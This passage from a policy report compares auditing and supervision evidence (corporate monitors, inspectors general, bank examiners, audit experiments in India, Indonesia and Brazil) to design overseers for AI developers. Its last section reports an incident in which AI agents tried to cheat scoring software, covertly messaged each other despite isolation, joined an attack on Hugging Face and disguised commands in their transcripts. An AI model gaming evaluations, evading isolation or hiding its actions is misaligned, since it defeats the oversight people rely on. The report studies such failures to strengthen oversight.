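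They favour a mixed team, in which a chief auditor on the company's staff brings in outside specialists. The outsiders add expertise and credibility, and the company can reserve its most sensitive material for its own employees, or even for the chief auditor alone. This seems a sensible precaution against outside thieves. But if the threat is the company's own leaders, it would make oversight depend on one employee, and Wells Fargo's experience suggests that a chief auditor with direct access to the board will not necessarily use it well.

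Auditors normally work from a plan that the board approves about a year ahead, and they review high-risk areas roughly once a year. AI developers change much faster than that. Gomez and colleagues suggest extra reviews after incidents, with each review typically taking six to eight weeks, and continuous automatic checks on logs and access controls. They acknowledge that automatic checks are expensive, need access to a great deal of sensitive data and need somebody to monitor them. Any executive on the board would also know from the annual plan what the auditors were going to examine and when, so the auditors would need the right to make unannounced checks.

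Schuett accepts that auditors would slow the company down and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. He also expects trouble finding people who understand both auditing and advanced AI. For these reasons he wants outside evaluators as well, and thinks the law may eventually have to require internal audit. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to make somebody responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board, though that person doesn't have to be an internal auditor.

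Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers. An engineer might trust auditors more than she trusts her managers, and she would not have to take dangerous technical details outside the company. But at Danske, the auditors confirmed the whistleblower's concerns and the executives still decided what to do. A developer that adopted the idea would need a rule, like the one for suspicious bank transactions, that sends complaints about an executive only to directors who are not implicated.

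## What statistical studies show about overseers' effects

Economists have tried to estimate the effects of corporate monitors and bank examiners by comparing offences or losses across many organisations. Inspectors general are better known for their own estimates of the value of their work.

### Counting settlements and monitors

For years nobody kept a full list of the settlements that put monitors into companies. The United States Sentencing Commission recorded companies sentenced by courts, but most companies that sign a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement are never sentenced. Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, described this gap in testimony to the Senate (Garrett, 2023). He and Jon Ashley filled it with the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a public database of federal cases against organisations. At its launch, the registry listed 3,028 settlements over 25 years,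 only 350 of them with large public companies (AALS, *UVA Law Professor Launches Corporate Crime Database*).

In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the 152 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that Justice Department prosecutors had negotiated since signing the first two in 1993. GAO reported in *DOJ's Use of Deferred and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, published that December, that the department had no measures of how much these agreements helped it fight corporate crime.

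Researchers have few monitorships to study. About a third of the agreements prosecutors have signed with companies since 2001 have required a monitor, and the number of agreements varies a lot from year to year. *Enforcement Uptick*, an article by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reports 45 in 2020 and only 14 in 2023. If a third of those 14 required a monitor, about five companies got one that way in 2023.

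### Which companies get a monitor

*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examines 193 agreements from Garrett's registry that listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019. Prosecutors required a monitor in 59 of them. Companies that had reported their own misconduct were about 20 percentage points less likely to get one. Companies with the largest payments were 33 to 42 points more likely to get one than those with the smallest. Independent directors made up an average of 74% of the board at companies with a monitor and 82% at the others. Size, debt and profitability made no clear difference.

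A simple comparison of reoffending rates would therefore be biased against monitors. *Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool, 2019), a report for Public Citizen, argues that the Justice Department's lenient agreements fail to deter repeat offenders. But raw counts of repeat offenders do not show how the same companies would have behaved after a prosecution, or with a monitor.

The bias can also favour monitors. A company usually gets one soon after its worst scandal, and many companies would improve after such a low point even without a monitor.

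### Offending while the monitor is there

Gallo and colleagues accounted for existing differences between companies with and without monitors by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose companies with monitors go from ten violations a year to eight, while companies without monitors stay at five. The monitored companies still have more violations, but they improved by 20% while the others did not improve. This method, known as difference-in-differences, attributes the 20% improvement to the monitors. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without monitors.

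The violations came from a database that the nonprofit Good Jobs First compiles from penalties imposed by 47 federal agencies. It listed 8,820 violations by these companies from 2000 to 2019, with a median of 20 per company. The table shows the study's basic estimates, converted to percentages. Each figure is the change in violations since before the original offence at companies with monitors, relative to companies without them. For the last column, the researchers first matched the two groups on characteristics of the companies and their agreements.

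| Period | All companies | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| After the offence, before the agreement | 6% fewer (could be chance) | 17% fewer (weak evidence) |
| While the agreement was in force | 23% fewer | 25% fewer |
| After the agreement ended | 9% fewer (could be chance) | 14% fewer (could be chance) |

In the full-sample versions of their analysis, Gallo and colleagues estimate that companies committed 18–25% fewer violations while the monitor was there, with no lasting effect. They translate this into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, but they appear to have applied the percentages to the average company's total of 46 violations over two decades. The average agreement lasted 30 months. At the same rate, a company would commit about six violations in that time, so a monitor would prevent one or perhaps two.

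The best reason to believe that monitors had some effect is that violations rose again after the monitors left, which would not be expected if companies were simply recovering from a bad year. The researchers also checked whether regulators had merely relaxed while a monitor was present, and found no drop in inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency. Administrations have also differed in how readily they impose monitors, so similar companies have received different treatment partly by chance, which helps separate the monitors' effect from other causes.

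Most of the 25% gap in the matched comparison had already opened before the agreement, when there was no monitor. The companies may have started to reform while negotiating with prosecutors, or they may already have been on a different trend from the companies they were matched with. Measured from the agreement, the monitors' contribution is nearer 9%. Because only 59 agreements required a monitor, the estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect that lasted after the monitors left.

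Most of the offences in the data differ from those that worry people about AI developers. Employment and environmental violations make up 62% of the total, while false accounting and price fixing, which senior executives are much more likely to commit themselves, together make up less than 2%. The database also covers only offences that an agency caught and penalised, so a monitor whose presence taught managers to hide violations better would look as effective as one who made them stop.

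To look for the mechanism, Gallo and colleagues used machine learning to measure how much executives' language reflected ethics and compliance in the unscripted parts of calls with investors. The measure rose while monitors were present and fell back afterwards. This fits the other results, though executives have good reason to talk about ethics while a monitor is present. The improvement lasted longer where the monitor had done similar work before or had stayed longer, which suggests that a long-serving overseer is better than a succession of short visits.

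Monitors also had a direct cost of about 2% of the company's net income, and companies with monitors filed fewer patents, a decline that persisted after the monitors left. AI developers would certainly raise the decline in patents, but it is hard to tell from patent data whether a company has become timid or has dropped projects that it should never have started.

### Ordered compliance programmes and new boards

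The same data offer some indirect evidence about compliance staff. Prosecutors told 82% of the companies to set up or improve a compliance programme. While the agreement was in force, these companies had about 24% fewer violations than the rest, relative to their earlier records. In the matched comparison the difference shrank to about 18%, which could be chance. Only about 35 companies had no such order. The data also show only whether prosecutors ordered a programme, not how much the company spent on it or whether the head of compliance reported to the chief executive or the board, which might matter much more.

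In the matched comparison, companies that prosecutors ordered to change their accounting or internal controls had 30% fewer violations both before signing the agreement and during it. The figure for the agreement period would therefore be misleading on its own.

In the matched comparison, companies ordered to change their boards had about 23% fewer violations during the agreement and 24% fewer afterwards, with no such gap before it. In the full sample the effect was smaller and weaker after the agreement ended. Some of the apparent effect of monitors may be due to these board changes, which often accompanied them. When the researchers controlled for board changes in the full sample, the monitors' effect fell to 18%, with only weak statistical support.

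Gallo and colleagues did not set out to test boards, and anyone examining eight kinds of requirement will probably find a pattern in one of them by chance. Still, the result makes sense for misconduct that starts at the top, because new directors can dismiss the chief executive and can stay longer than a monitor, who leaves after a few years.

### How inspectors general calculate their savings

Inspectors general are difficult to study by comparing agencies with and without one, because few large federal bodies lack one. They usually defend their budgets by citing a return per dollar. The *Annual Report to the President and Congress* from CIGIE, their shared council, puts potential savings for the 2025 fiscal year at $65.6 billion, which is about $17 for every dollar of their combined $3.9 billion budget.

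The $65.6 billion has three parts. "Funds to be put to better use" ($22.9 billion) is money that an agency could save or spend better if it followed a recommendation. "Questioned costs" ($22.1 billion) are past payments that auditors doubt the agency should have made. "Investigative receivables and recoveries" ($20.6 billion) are fines, restitution and settlements from investigations, plus voluntary repayments.

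Suppose an inspector general finds that an agency paid $2 million for school meals no child ate, and recommends recovering the money. The inspector general also recommends checking attendance registers, which it expects would save another $3 million. Publishing the report adds $5 million to the inspector general's reported savings, even if the agency rejects both recommendations or the supplier has gone bankrupt.

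Even the third part includes money the government may never collect, because it counts what courts have ordered people to pay, whether or not they can. A Nevada man who received more than $11 million in fraudulent pandemic loans spent much of it on gambling, cars and houses. A court ordered him to repay over $11 million, and the government is unlikely to recover all of it.

If the 2025 calculation used only this third part, the return would be about $5 per dollar instead of $17. That would still be a good return, though the budget leaves out the prosecutors and FBI agents who worked on many of the same cases, and the intelligence agencies' inspectors general, whose budgets are secret. On the benefit side, nobody can count the fraud that people did not attempt because they feared an investigation.

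| Fiscal year | Better use ($bn) | Questioned costs ($bn) | Ordered or repaid ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Share ordered or repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 19.7 | 53.0 | 37% |
| 2021 | 55.6 | 7.0 | 12.1 | 74.7 | 16% |
| 2022 | 47.4 | 16.1 | 6.6 | 70.1 | 9% |
| 2023 | 74.6 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 93.1 | 12% |
| 2024 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 18.4 | 71.2 | 26% |
| 2025 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 65.6 | 31% |

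The total savings reported by federal inspectors general peaked in 2023, when court-ordered payments and repayments by suspects were comparatively small, and fell by almost a quarter in 2024, when those payments were much larger. A few very large recommendations can probably change the total by tens of billions of dollars. Reported savings were about $18 per dollar spent on the offices in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CIGIE Report IGs Saved Over 71 Billion in FY24*. The ratio fell slightly in 2025, but that drop is almost no evidence about the effects of President Trump's dismissals of inspectors general that January. Sums that courts ordered or suspects repaid rose by 12% in 2025, but investigators had presumably started many of those cases years earlier. A government-wide total also can't show whether offices did worse while they lacked a permanent inspector general.

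Many recommendations stay open for a long time. In the 2021 fiscal year, CIGIE listed more than 12,800 open recommendations from the 58 inspectors general who took part in its public database. The Government Accountability Office counts its results more strictly, by tying financial benefits to recommendations that Congress or an agency has acted on. GAO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) attributes about $725 billion in benefits to such action since 2011. It calls the figure a rough estimate, but it also reports that Congress and agencies had fully addressed 71% of GAO's recommendations and partly addressed another 6%. Inspectors general could publish the same breakdown.

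Some of the most valuable work inspectors general do cannot be measured in dollars. After press reports of harassment at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, its inspector general investigated and found that certain senior officials had behaved inappropriately. None of the five officials the inquiry examined still works there. An inquiry like that adds little or nothing to an inspector general's total savings. Judging an AI overseer by a similar total, such as the number of security flaws it found, would give it a reason to report many small flaws and avoid investigating executives.

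### Banks that got more attention

Studies of bank supervision come closer to showing cause and effect, because some banks have received more or less supervision for reasons that had little to do with their conduct. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts, each with staff who concentrate on its largest banks. A bank that ranks third by size in its district might therefore get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks tenth in another.

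Using records of examiners' hours from 2006 to 2014, the researchers first found that a bank among the five largest in its district received 15–50% more hours than a bank of similar size that was not, they reported on the blog Liberty Street Economics (2016). The records covered banking groups with about 96% of the industry's assets, according to slides from the New York Fed. The researchers then matched top-ranked banks with similar lower-ranked banks in other districts and compared the banks' results from 1991 to 2014.

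Top-ranked banks had about 15–25% fewer bad loans, as a share of all loans. For example, if borrowers had stopped paying on 2% of loans at lower-ranked banks, the figure at top-ranked banks would have been 1.5–1.7%. The researchers estimate that 20% more examiner hours reduced the volatility of a bank's earnings by 9–10%, making the bank safer by about as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital would. The benefit was largest in downturns. Top-ranked banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

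The main weakness of Hirtle and colleagues' study is that the largest bank in a region may differ from others in ways that matching does not capture. It may, for example, face less competition and so have less reason to take risks. They accept that they cannot rule this out. They also work for the New York Fed, which itself supervises banks.

The bank studies used bad loans and volatility because large banks fail too rarely to compare failure rates. Anyone measuring an overseer's effect at AI developers would also need signs that appear more often than serious misuse, such as gaps in usage logs or overdue repairs. These would be weaker evidence than bad loans, because unpaid loans eventually appear in a bank's accounts, while an executive's misuse of a model may leave no measurable trace.

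Hirtle and colleagues also describe several related studies. Rezende and Wu compared banks on either side of a cutoff in the rule that sets how often examiners must visit, and found that banks examined more often had higher profits and lower loan losses. Two other studies, one by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela and one by Hagendorff, Lim and Armitage, found that banks took more risk and became less profitable after supervisors closed nearby field offices. Rezende found that banks that changed supervisors by switching between national and state charters typically received a better rating from the new supervisor. Some of these banks may have deserved the better rating, but the pattern is a reason against letting AI developers choose among competing evaluators.

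### When the examiners left

The most dramatic evidence comes from an office move in the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans, and had their own regional supervisors. According to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche, one of these supervisors was told to move its headquarters from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas "as rapidly as possible". Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department left instead. Two field agents remained to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

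Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared thrifts that had lost their examiners with thrifts under identical rules in districts that had kept theirs. Those that had lost their examiners took on much more risk. They made riskier loans, grew faster and relied on weaker forms of capital. In 1986 the government sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

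The thrifts were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more. In the published version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche attribute part of the extra cost to delays in closing insolvent thrifts.

The region's economic troubles in the 1980s might explain some of the failures, but in a later draft Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns at similar institutions that had a different supervisor. Bank Director calls the move political, and the experiment would be less reliable if thrift owners had lobbied for the move to escape their examiners. Even so, supervision is the most natural explanation, since the risk-taking stopped when the examiners came back.

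The rules for these thrifts had not changed. Within a few years, their owners responded to the fact that no one was likely to check on them. The Federal Reserve's planned staff cuts are much milder, but this history gives some reason to worry about them.

### Does stricter supervision cost growth?

Banks often complain that strict examiners stop them from lending, and Hirtle and colleagues report that most earlier studies did link tougher standards with slower loan growth or more cautious lending. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, tested the claim using the closure of the federal thrift supervisor. The thrifts it had overseen moved to stricter supervisors, so one might have expected them to lend less.

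Granja and Leuz found that thrifts transferred to stricter supervisors increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% on average. The increase was concentrated in thrifts that had plenty of capital, especially those that changed how they were managed after the transfer. Strict supervisors may have pushed managers to fix lending practices that had been holding the business back. Thrifts with little capital had less room to benefit, and the same may be true of an AI developer that is short of money and racing to release its next model.

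## Field experiments on auditors: who pays, who assigns, how often

Economists have run randomised experiments with pollution auditors in India and road audits in Indonesia, and Brazil's government has chosen whom to audit by lottery. Researchers who study bank supervision have to rely instead on natural experiments, such as a supervisor's office moving to another city.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

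Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

Under the scheme's rules, an audit firm could lose its licence for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so many auditors were probably not taking them all. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

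Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator's help on 473 plants, most of them textile factories. A lottery placed 233 of the plants under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then did "back-checks", repeating a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year the fund tied pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

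The engineers also re-measured some plants that had stayed under the old rules. There, auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Implausibly many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant appears to comply without seeming suspiciously clean. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

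| Rules | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The table shows that auditors under the new rules still reported far more readings just below the limit than the engineers found, so some false reporting continued.

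About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which were still over the limit afterwards.

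Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

The fall in emissions is less certain than the fall in false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year. Under the old rules, these seem to have included the dirtiest plants, and better incentives for auditors do little about plants that submit no audit.

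### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers tested the reform as a package, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. Back-checks would also achieve little if plants chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the samples.

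Some of the evidence helps separate the effects of the reform's parts. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. So the reform changed how firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones. Higher income alone cannot explain the change either, because a firm could have spent the extra money on all its audits.

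The accuracy bonus probably helped too. During the first year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell from season to season, presumably because the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no similar jump in the comparison group. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the jump. The evidence on back-checks is more tentative, but auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after engineers had unexpectedly re-measured one of their plants.

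The evidence is weakest on payment from a central fund, the part that proposals for AI evaluators most often borrow, because no plant in the experiment had central payment without the other changes. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. They expect auditors who aren't checked to keep any extra money or share it with their clients.

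They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

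### Bias that auditors don't notice

Many of the auditors in Gujarat must have known that their numbers were false, but auditors can also favour a client without realising it. In a laboratory study, *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked volunteers to value a company. Those with ties to one side of a possible sale gave valuations that favoured that side. The bias remained when the researchers paid them for accurate private opinions, which suggests that the volunteers believed their own valuations.

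Real auditors might do better than laboratory volunteers because they have professional training and a licence to lose, or worse because their clients can reward them for years. Evidence from credit ratings is consistent with the laboratory result. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

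An accuracy bonus works best where there is a right answer to compare with, such as the amount of ammonia in waste water. Many of an AI evaluator's conclusions will depend more on judgment, as valuing a company does. If a model deletes a file it was told to keep, an evaluator has to judge whether this was a mistake or an attempt to hide something. An evaluator who likes the developer's staff may sincerely conclude that it was a mistake, and a bonus would not correct that. Having two teams judge the same evidence without seeing each other's conclusions would be safer.

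### Random inspections and inspectors' judgement

The regulator in Gujarat also sends its own inspectors to factories. In a second experiment, which overlapped with the audit reform, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of inspection for some plants and chose the timing and targets of the extra visits at random. Plants that received more inspections only slightly improved their compliance. (To keep the two experiments apart, the researchers left these plants out when they measured the audit reform's effect on emissions.)

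The likely reason is that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. Suppose 10 of 100 plants pollute at more than ten times the limit, and inspectors have a fair idea which ones from complaints and past visits. If inspectors choose ten plants to visit, they might catch six of these polluters. If a lottery chooses the ten plants, they would catch one on average. The other nine visits would go to plants that are clean or slightly over the limit, and the regulator rarely imposes heavy penalties on those.

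Inspectors concentrated the visits they chose themselves on the plants they expected to be the dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model of the regulator and the plants to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would cut emissions further.

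Random selection is still important for the back-checks in the audit reform, because an auditor who could predict them would be careful only at the plants due to be checked. It also protects against inspectors avoiding a powerful firm, which is easy when they have full discretion. An overseer of an AI developer would need both random and targeted visits, and would probably spend more of its time on places it had reason to suspect.

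### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800, and an elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before construction started that auditors would certainly come. Olken randomized by subdistrict because news of an audit could frighten officials in neighboring villages.

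Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug ten small holes at random points in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so Olken also built four short test roads with no theft to measure normal losses.

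On average, about 24% of reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in villages that expected one. One reason may be that the auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as problems with the records, and rarely found evidence that could prove a crime. Officials could still be embarrassed, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

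The audits also seem to have moved some of the corruption into hiring, since project officials in audited villages gave more jobs to their own relatives. An executive who knew that an overseer was reading the logs of the company's main models might similarly move a project to a smaller model or an outside supplier.

Olken also tried to get villagers to watch the officials. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average effect on missing spending was small and could have been chance. Invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal interest in checking, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost.

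The comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools distributed all of them. When village officials helped distribute the forms, they could give them to their supporters. An AI developer that invites employees to report concerns through their own managers is likely to have the same problem.

Olken's experiment covers one project in each village and compares a small chance of an audit with certainty, so it cannot show what a 30% chance would do, or whether officials would become less afraid after a few audits that led to no punishment. The audits may have worked better than the random inspections in Gujarat because officials were warned before anyone had spent the money, and because officials in every audited village, not only the worst ones, faced the same embarrassment.

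### Brazil's audit lottery

Starting in 2003, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. It published the findings and passed them to prosecutors. The lottery could draw the same municipality more than once, so researchers could fairly compare municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time.

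Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and raised the chance of later legal action by about 20%. Audits might work through voters, who can remove corrupt mayors or deter others from corruption, or through consequences unrelated to elections, such as prosecution and a ruined reputation. The researchers modeled how mayors respond to each and concluded that most of the reduction came from the consequences unrelated to elections.

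That conclusion is useful for AI developers, whose chief executives do not face voters. But the division between causes depends on the model's assumptions and does not separate fear of prosecution from fear of disgrace. Brazil's auditors also supplied the measure of corruption. Olken's engineers could find stolen gravel that auditors had missed, but nobody made an equivalent check in Brazil, so some of the 8% drop in corruption might reflect mayors who had learned to hide corruption from auditors.

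### Paying and assigning AI evaluators

A shared fund would be fairly easy to copy for AI. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10–50 million for a top company, to a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Having the fund choose assessors would matter more than having it pay them, since the Gujarat experiment gives little reason to expect a fund to help if developers still selected their own assessors.

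Evaluators paid by a fund would also still depend partly on developers, who can reward them with things other than money. An evaluator's reputation depends on early access to new models and permission to publish interesting results. A developer that disliked a report could be slower to answer the next request for access. Any agreement that moved payment to a fund would therefore also have to set the terms of access.

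Random assignment is harder. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms and several hundred plants in its first year, so a plant could not easily predict or cultivate its next auditor. If only four organisations were able to evaluate a frontier developer and each served for two years, the developer would know that one of the four would come next, and the first would return by the ninth year if they took turns. The developer would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with all of them, perhaps by hiring their staff.

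Having few assessors might help, because auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, as Duflo and colleagues note, though they add that American experience shows this is not enough to keep reports reliable. They also suggest assignments of more than a year in complex industries, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For a frontier developer, long terms with a ban on immediate reappointment would be more practical than a yearly lottery, with someone other than the developer choosing the assessor.

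### Checking the evaluators

Back-checks were probably the most valuable part of the Gujarat reform for anyone designing an AI overseer, and they are the hardest to copy. A factory that discharges dirty water in March is probably still doing so two weeks later, and a road stays in place, so engineers can measure both again at little cost. An AI developer's conduct often leaves nothing to re-measure except logs, which somebody may have deleted.

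A second team could easily repeat some of an evaluator's work. It could reread a sample of the logs that the first evaluator judged harmless and, if the developer keeps a copy of each version of a model, rerun a sample of the safety tests. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that might go further, in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. For instance, a government office could arrange for harmless but forbidden requests to appear in the logs and count how often evaluators noticed them. This would test the evaluators' attention and honesty, but it would not reveal misconduct that never reached the logs.

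The 20% rate of back-checks also suited a setting where auditors lied often. If engineers repeat each reading with a probability of 20%, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11% chance that none of them is checked, while an auditor who falsifies one has an 80% chance. The second case may be closer to AI oversight, because the leaders of an AI developer might need an evaluator to overlook only one thing.

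Random sampling of logs has a similar limit. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks in a month, and 20 of them belong to a secret project. A random sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 0.2% chance of including any of the 20. Sampling would be good at measuring widespread carelessness, as it was when Glenn Fine's staff reviewed FBI files. To find rare, deliberate abuse, evaluators would have to choose where to look, using information from employees, security alerts and records of who holds unusual permissions.

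Penalties mattered in most of these settings. Factories in Gujarat cleaned up where they risked losing their electricity, and Brazilian mayors seem to have feared penalties such as prosecution. In Indonesian villages, where officials live among the people they stole from, reading the audit findings in public was enough to change some behaviour. Publicity might affect a chief executive less, especially if a redacted report describes the misconduct only in general terms. Without a likely penalty, better evaluation could make reports more accurate without changing the conduct they describe.

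There are too few frontier developers to repeat any of these experiments across companies, but one developer could run an experiment on its own staff. It might choose half of its research teams by lottery, tell them that evaluators will read all their agents' logs for three months, and then compare how often the two halves bypassed safety rules. It would have to keep teams that work closely together in the same group, as Olken did with neighbouring villages. Such an experiment could show whether expecting an evaluation changes how engineers behave, but it would not test the executives who approved it.

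## Outside evaluators inside AI developers in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The first visits were short, and each company decided whom to admit and what they could examine. In September the chief executives of both companies promised much wider access. The table covers three of the four questions about overseers for each arrangement. None of these evaluators could compel anything, which answers the fourth.

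| Arrangement | Who chose and paid the evaluators | What they could see | To whom they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | Anthropic, on an employee's initiative; METR's policy is to take no fee | Part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | Anthropic and the public |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, July–August | OpenAI invited them; METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models | The agents' messages, about 1,300 records of agents' work, answers from staff | OpenAI, then the public after redactions |
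| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | OpenAI agreed to host them; METR's policy is to take no fee | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | OpenAI in full, the public in summary |
| Accenture at Anthropic, announced in September | Anthropic chose it and pays | Access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic | Anthropic says no reporting standard exists yet |
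| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced in November | OpenAI chose them | Selected models and records, and some approved staff | OpenAI, then the public after redactions |

### Three short visits

According to METR's risk report, an Anthropic employee initiated the three-week review at the company in March, which found several new weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the two sides had only tentative plans for a follow-up. Some employees evidently want outside scrutiny and can arrange it, but scrutiny that depends on one willing employee may end when that person leaves.

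The summer investigation at OpenAI followed a real attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat the scoring software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of these joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring software worked.

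OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood could examine how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. They could not look into earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how the company had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not assess whether managers had missed warnings or chosen adequate fixes.

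The investigators were due to spend two days on site. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set of transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning. The extra visits prevented at least one mistake. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

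Even the fuller records were unreliable in places. Charnock and colleagues report an estimate that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had at some point disguised one command as another. An executive with control over the logs could presumably conceal activity more thoroughly.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It also limited that version to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. But METR and Redwood had secured the right to describe the terms of their work, and a statement at the top of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement is a small concession for the developer and lets readers judge how far to trust the rest of the report.

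In a footnote, the investigators admit that they felt some pressure because they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. This affected their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. The New York Fed's examiners also avoided confrontation because they feared losing access to information, even though they had a legal right to enter the banks. METR had no such right at OpenAI.

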